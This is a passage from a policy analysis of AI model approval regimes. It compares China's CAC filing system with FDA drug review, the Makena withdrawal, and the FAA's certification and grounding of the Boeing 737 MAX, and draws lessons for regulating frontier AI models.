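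The company will also need the same office to approve its next product. The CAC is both a Communist Party body and a state agency, and Chinese judges work under the Party's leadership, so a judge would be reluctant to overrule the CAC on what counts as politically acceptable speech.

### Whether filing has slowed developers

Early releases faced substantial delays. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until August 31, after the interim measures took effect. The first draft of the rules required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reported that this would have set Chinese companies back by months, since their models relied on data from the wider internet. Officials dropped the requirement.

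Security assessment and filing may now delay a new service's release in China by about two months. The delay matters because competitors release new models every few weeks, and it probably hurts a start-up with one product more than it hurts Alibaba. But while a company waits, it can keep training the model, use it internally, sell access abroad and publish the weights. Updates may not always have to wait. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October, although it may have counted some updated models as new services.

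Chinese developers see a shortage of chips as a bigger constraint than the filing system. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China was two years behind America because it had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. The filing system has probably delayed products much more than research. An American law that covered internal use, or required approval before training, would give developers less freedom, so China's experience is poor evidence that such a law would do little to slow them.

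### Approvals without published reasons

The CAC publishes lists of the services that passed, without giving reasons. Developers can't learn where the limits are from other companies' rejections, so their safest course is to filter more than the rules require, as long as they wrongly refuse no more than 5% of questions. This makes private advice from officials valuable, and well-connected companies will get it more easily.

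The rules can also be slow to appear. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the standards authorities issued the filing standard on April 25, 2025, but didn't upload it until June 30, about four months before it took effect.

Because regulators don't give reasons for their decisions, regulatory capture is also harder to detect. Beijing's officials boast that their city leads the country in completed filings, and they coach the companies whose applications they review. They have a motive to help local developers pass. The national CAC's review is a check on this, but it publishes no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever overrules a provincial office, or whether a well-connected company passed with a worse model than one still awaiting approval.

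## Drug and aircraft regulators: approval, suspension, appeal and capture

American drug and aircraft regulators have a longer and much fuller record than China's young filing system, which has produced little public evidence of how well it works. Companies have needed federal clearance for new drugs since 1938 and for new aircraft designs since the 1920s. Both regulators have cleared products that they later had to remove from use, and critics have accused both of serving the companies they oversee.

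### Approvals, refusals and clinical holds

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids a company to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

The FDA can attach conditions to an approval. It can limit who may prescribe or dispense a risky drug, much as a conditional release limits who can use an AI model. Under accelerated approval, it can also approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence and require another study afterwards.

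If the FDA finds an application inadequate, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the defects. The company can fix them and apply again, or ask for a hearing on a formal refusal. It can't go straight to court, because the letter is not a final decision; the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge on that ground in *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2022). The FDA kept most of these letters confidential until 2025, when it began publishing them with trade secrets removed.

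A company that disagrees with FDA reviewers' scientific judgment can also appeal to the reviewers' superiors, one level at a time. The superiors consider only the evidence that the reviewers had, and the FDA aims to answer most of these appeals within 30 days.

The FDA also controls the testing of new drugs on people. Under FDA procedures, a company can begin a trial 30 days after the agency receives its application, unless officials impose a clinical hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one. Officials must try to resolve the problem through discussion before imposing a hold, and according to FDA guidance, this resolves most potential holds. The FDA says that only the head of a review division can impose a hold, and that the agency must give the company written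 reasons within 30 days.

The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) added a requirement that the agency answer within 30 days when a company asks it to lift a hold. The 30 days begin only when the company has responded to every defect the agency listed, and the agency can answer that the hold continues because it has found new defects. The deadline therefore doesn't guarantee that the hold will be lifted. The FRONTIER Act's 14-day limit for answering requests to lift an emergency order has the same weakness.

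### Makena's 30 months on appeal

Makena was an injection for preventing premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, after a trial found fewer premature births among women who took it. The company had to run a second trial to confirm that the drug also made newborns healthier.

That trial had 1,708 patients, almost four times as many as the first. It found no significant benefit for newborns and no significant reduction in premature births, as Witten explains in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023). The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to withdraw the drug in October 2019. The agency's drug center proposed withdrawal a year later, but the manufacturer, which Covis Pharma then bought, had a right to a hearing.

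| Date | Event | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 5, 2020 | The drug center proposes withdrawal | 0 |
| October 14, 2020 | The company requests a hearing | 9 |
| December 4, 2020 | The company submits its evidence, after an extension | 60 |
| August 18, 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing | 317 |
| October 17, 2022 | The three-day hearing begins | 742 |
| January 19, 2023 | Witten, who presided, recommends withdrawal | 836 |
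| April 6, 2023 | The FDA withdraws its approval | 913 |

Makena stayed on sale throughout. About 80% of the delay came before the hearing opened. During that time, the two sides argued over documents, and Witten settled the questions for an advisory committee and chose some of its members. The company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence, but the agency took ten months to grant the request.

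The committee, made up mostly of outside doctors, voted 15–0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit for newborns. It voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective, and 14–1 against leaving it on sale during another trial. Several members pointed out that nobody had proved the drug ineffective, but that was not enough to keep it on sale because the company had to show that it worked.

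Makena's first trial took place in the United States and its second mostly abroad. Some speakers at the hearing feared that the FDA would take a useful drug from Black American women because it had failed in white European women. The drug center's analysis found no sign in the first trial that the effect differed by race. Covis proposed keeping Makena on the market for a high-risk group, but it had identified that group from only 87 of the second trial's patients. Witten found that this evidence justified another study but not continued sales.

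Patients who took Makena during the appeal risked side effects such as blood clots and depression (Fortune, 2023) for no demonstrated benefit. But Covis said use of the drug had fallen by 45% since the second trial was published. Publishing the result protected many patients before the FDA finished its procedure.

The FDA also kept the people who had proposed the withdrawal away from the final decision. The drug center argued its case as a party, while an official from another center presided. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, stepped aside because she had worked on the matter earlier. An appeal by Anthropic to the Commerce Department in June 2026 would have had no such separation, though the department could copy the FDA's arrangement without a new law.

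The withdrawal took effect immediately and covered eight generic applications, according to the FDA (2023). The FDA acknowledged that some doses were already in circulation. Fortune called the withdrawal the first time the agency had forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In every earlier case, the manufacturer had withdrawn its drug once the FDA made its intention clear.

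In December 2022, Congress replaced the hearing in future accelerated-approval cases with a meeting and a written appeal to an official who took no part in proposing the withdrawal. The health secretary can also suspend any drug's approval before a hearing, but only after personally finding an "imminent hazard", which a drug that is merely ineffective is unlikely to pose. A secretary did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

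### Deadlines, industry fees and safety

In the 1970s and 1980s, critics complained mainly that the FDA was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

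*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how review deadlines changed the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under a six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals did not follow this pattern before the deadlines were introduced.

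Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety records of 337 drugs reviewed under the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suspected that reviewers rushed the last stage, when they settle the label and risk-management plans.

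FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, added other possible explanations and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA had an interest in that result, but Carpenter had already corrected an earlier study. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. After the corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

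There is therefore strong evidence that officials hurry to meet deadlines, but the evidence that this makes drugs less safe is suggestive and disputed. Withdrawals are rare, so a few mistakes in the data can change the result. Clinical Research News' *PDUFA and the Increase in Drug Withdrawals* (2014) describes another study of 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, which found more warnings and withdrawals after the 1992 law. Comparing the two periods can't show whether faster reviews caused the increase or the FDA became better at detecting problems.

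Slow reviews also harm patients who are waiting for good drugs. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away no more than about 56,000. The estimate of loss covers drugs that were later withdrawn, but not harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, valued the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

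None of these studies shows that the industry bought approvals. A company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and officials can meet a deadline by rejecting an application. The agency's dependence on the money is a better reason for concern. Fees paid for about half of its spending on new-drug reviews in 2008, and by 2014 they had reached $760 million a year, according to *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval* (Wolfe, 2014). Congress must renew the program every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry first.

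### What Boeing's delegates didn't pass on

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft and then the airworthiness of each plane. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a modern airliner, so federal law lets it delegate some of the work to private individuals, including the manufacturer's employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing paid the salaries of the "authorized representatives" who checked compliance for the FAA.

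The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. Boeing had fitted the plane with larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions, and had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and most pilots did not know it existed.

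Delegates knew about some of the problems. In 2013, an authorized representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which helped Boeing avoid closer FAA review and extra pilot training. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not tell the FAA. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to report the result.

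On October 29, 2018, a bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

The committee blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA, among other causes. It documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the internal emails and the survey are strong evidence regardless of which party collected them.

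Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the committee said reflected badly on the rules. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' delegates individually and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019. In September 2025, it let the company resume issuing them in alternate weeks.

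### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate, and the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that also investigates accidents. An appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold unless the FAA declares an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the board to review that declaration, and the board has five days to decide. If the board finds no emergency, the order is put on hold during the appeal. The board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days, and the holder can then go to court.

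This is close to the early review that the FRONTIER Act lacks. But the reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably now lets the president dismiss the board's members at will.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under a different emergency power, which applies to everyone who flies a particular aircraft. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect immediately and had no end date, though planes already in the air could land. Anyone with a "substantial interest" could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

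The FAA was late to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the Lion Air crash, it warned pilots about the nose-down problem but let the plane keep flying. An internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. China grounded the plane on March 11, 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA suspended flights in Europe on March 12 (*Suspension of Flight Operations*, 2019). The FAA followed on March 13, after dozens of countries had acted, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

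President Trump himself announced the grounding of U.S. Boeing 737 Max planes (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019). According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing said it had recommended the grounding that day but still had "full confidence" in the plane. Boeing therefore had little reason to challenge the order in court.

The FAA cited new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data, which showed that the crashes were similar enough that they might have had the same cause. It did not claim to have found a design defect. This was a modest finding for such a drastic order, but the danger was clear and the agency published its reasons.

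It also allowed flights without passengers for testing, repairs and storage, and offered experimental certificates for planes with design changes, so Boeing could keep working on the fix. The Commerce Department's letter on Fable 5, by contrast, required a licence even for Anthropic's own foreign engineers to use the model.

The repair, which people expected to be a quick software fix, took longer because investigators kept finding other problems. The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) lifted the 737 MAX grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. Airlines still had to make the required changes to each plane, retrain pilots and carry out maintenance before flying passengers, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). European regulators lifted their own grounding in January 2021.

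The FAA acted much faster when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. It grounded 171 planes the next day and approved an inspection procedure for returning them to service less than three weeks later.

### How outsiders can challenge an approval

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to change or revoke a decision. The agency has 180 days to respond, but it can reply that it needs more time. In 2002, opponents of the abortion drug mifepristone petitioned against its approval, and the FDA denied the petition in 2016.

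A petitioner can sue the FDA for taking too long to answer, but under the limits described in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a judge could only order the agency to answer, not dictate what the answer should be.

A petitioner needs standing to challenge the answer itself. In its 2024 mifepristone decision, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected several of the opponents' arguments for standing. Doctors said they might have to act against their conscience by treating women with complications, but the Court found that federal law already let them refuse. They also said these patients would take up their time and resources. The Court found this too speculative and warned that accepting it would let doctors challenge almost any relaxed safety rule. Medical associations cited the money they had spent opposing the FDA, but the Court held that such spending doesn't give an organization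 standing.

An AI safety group that had spent a year testing a dangerous model would lose for the same reason. The Court accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and opponents would then have to persuade the agency, Congress or voters.

Competitors have a better chance, because courts usually accept lost sales as an injury. A developer could challenge a rival's improper approval, but it might choose not to, because it would need the same officials to approve its own next model and might prefer a lenient regulator to a fair one. States may be able to sue too. Missouri, Kansas and Idaho pursued the mifepristone case after the ruling, arguing partly that the looser rules cost their public health programs money. A state might make a similar argument if its computers had been hit by AI-assisted attacks.

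Outsiders also need evidence. The passenger group FlyersRights asked for the technical documents behind the FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX fly again. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit let the agency withhold them as Boeing's confidential information.

### Lessons for AI models

The FDA's standard target for reviewing a new drug is ten months, and removing Makena from the market took 30 months. Many frontier models would be out of date before either process ended, so the safety board's five-day review of an emergency would suit them much better.

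The 30-day rule for drug trials could suit a limited preview of a hosted model. The developer could begin with a named group of users unless officials objected within 30 days and gave reasons. The rule would work poorly for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them if officials miss the deadline. The regulator would also need enough staff, since the FDA's record suggests that officials will rush if they must to meet a deadline.

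Disputes about AI tests will be harder to settle than the one over Makena. The FDA and the company had decided in advance what the second trial would measure, and Covis agreed that it had not confirmed a benefit for newborns. Anthropic and the administration had no agreed threshold for the seriousness of a jailbreak. A drug trial also estimates an average effect, while a test of a dangerous model looks for a rare failure that an attacker can repeat at will. MCAS is a closer comparison because it was harmless on most flights but deadly when one sensor failed.

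The small number of leading AI developers also makes the FAA's experience more relevant than the FDA's. The FAA oversees one American manufacturer of large airliners and depends on that company's engineers for much of its information. An AI regulator would depend on a few laboratories in the same way. Testers should be required to report dangers directly to the government, and protected if their employer objects. The FRONTIER Act would require its private assessors to report this way only when the danger is imminent.

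Foreign regulators helped correct the FAA's mistake because they controlled their own airspace and had less reason to protect Boeing. The European Commission could do the same for a hosted model, but its evidence might be less clear. Regulators knew within hours which aircraft had crashed in Ethiopia, whereas investigators may take months to identify the model that helped an attacker, or never identify it.
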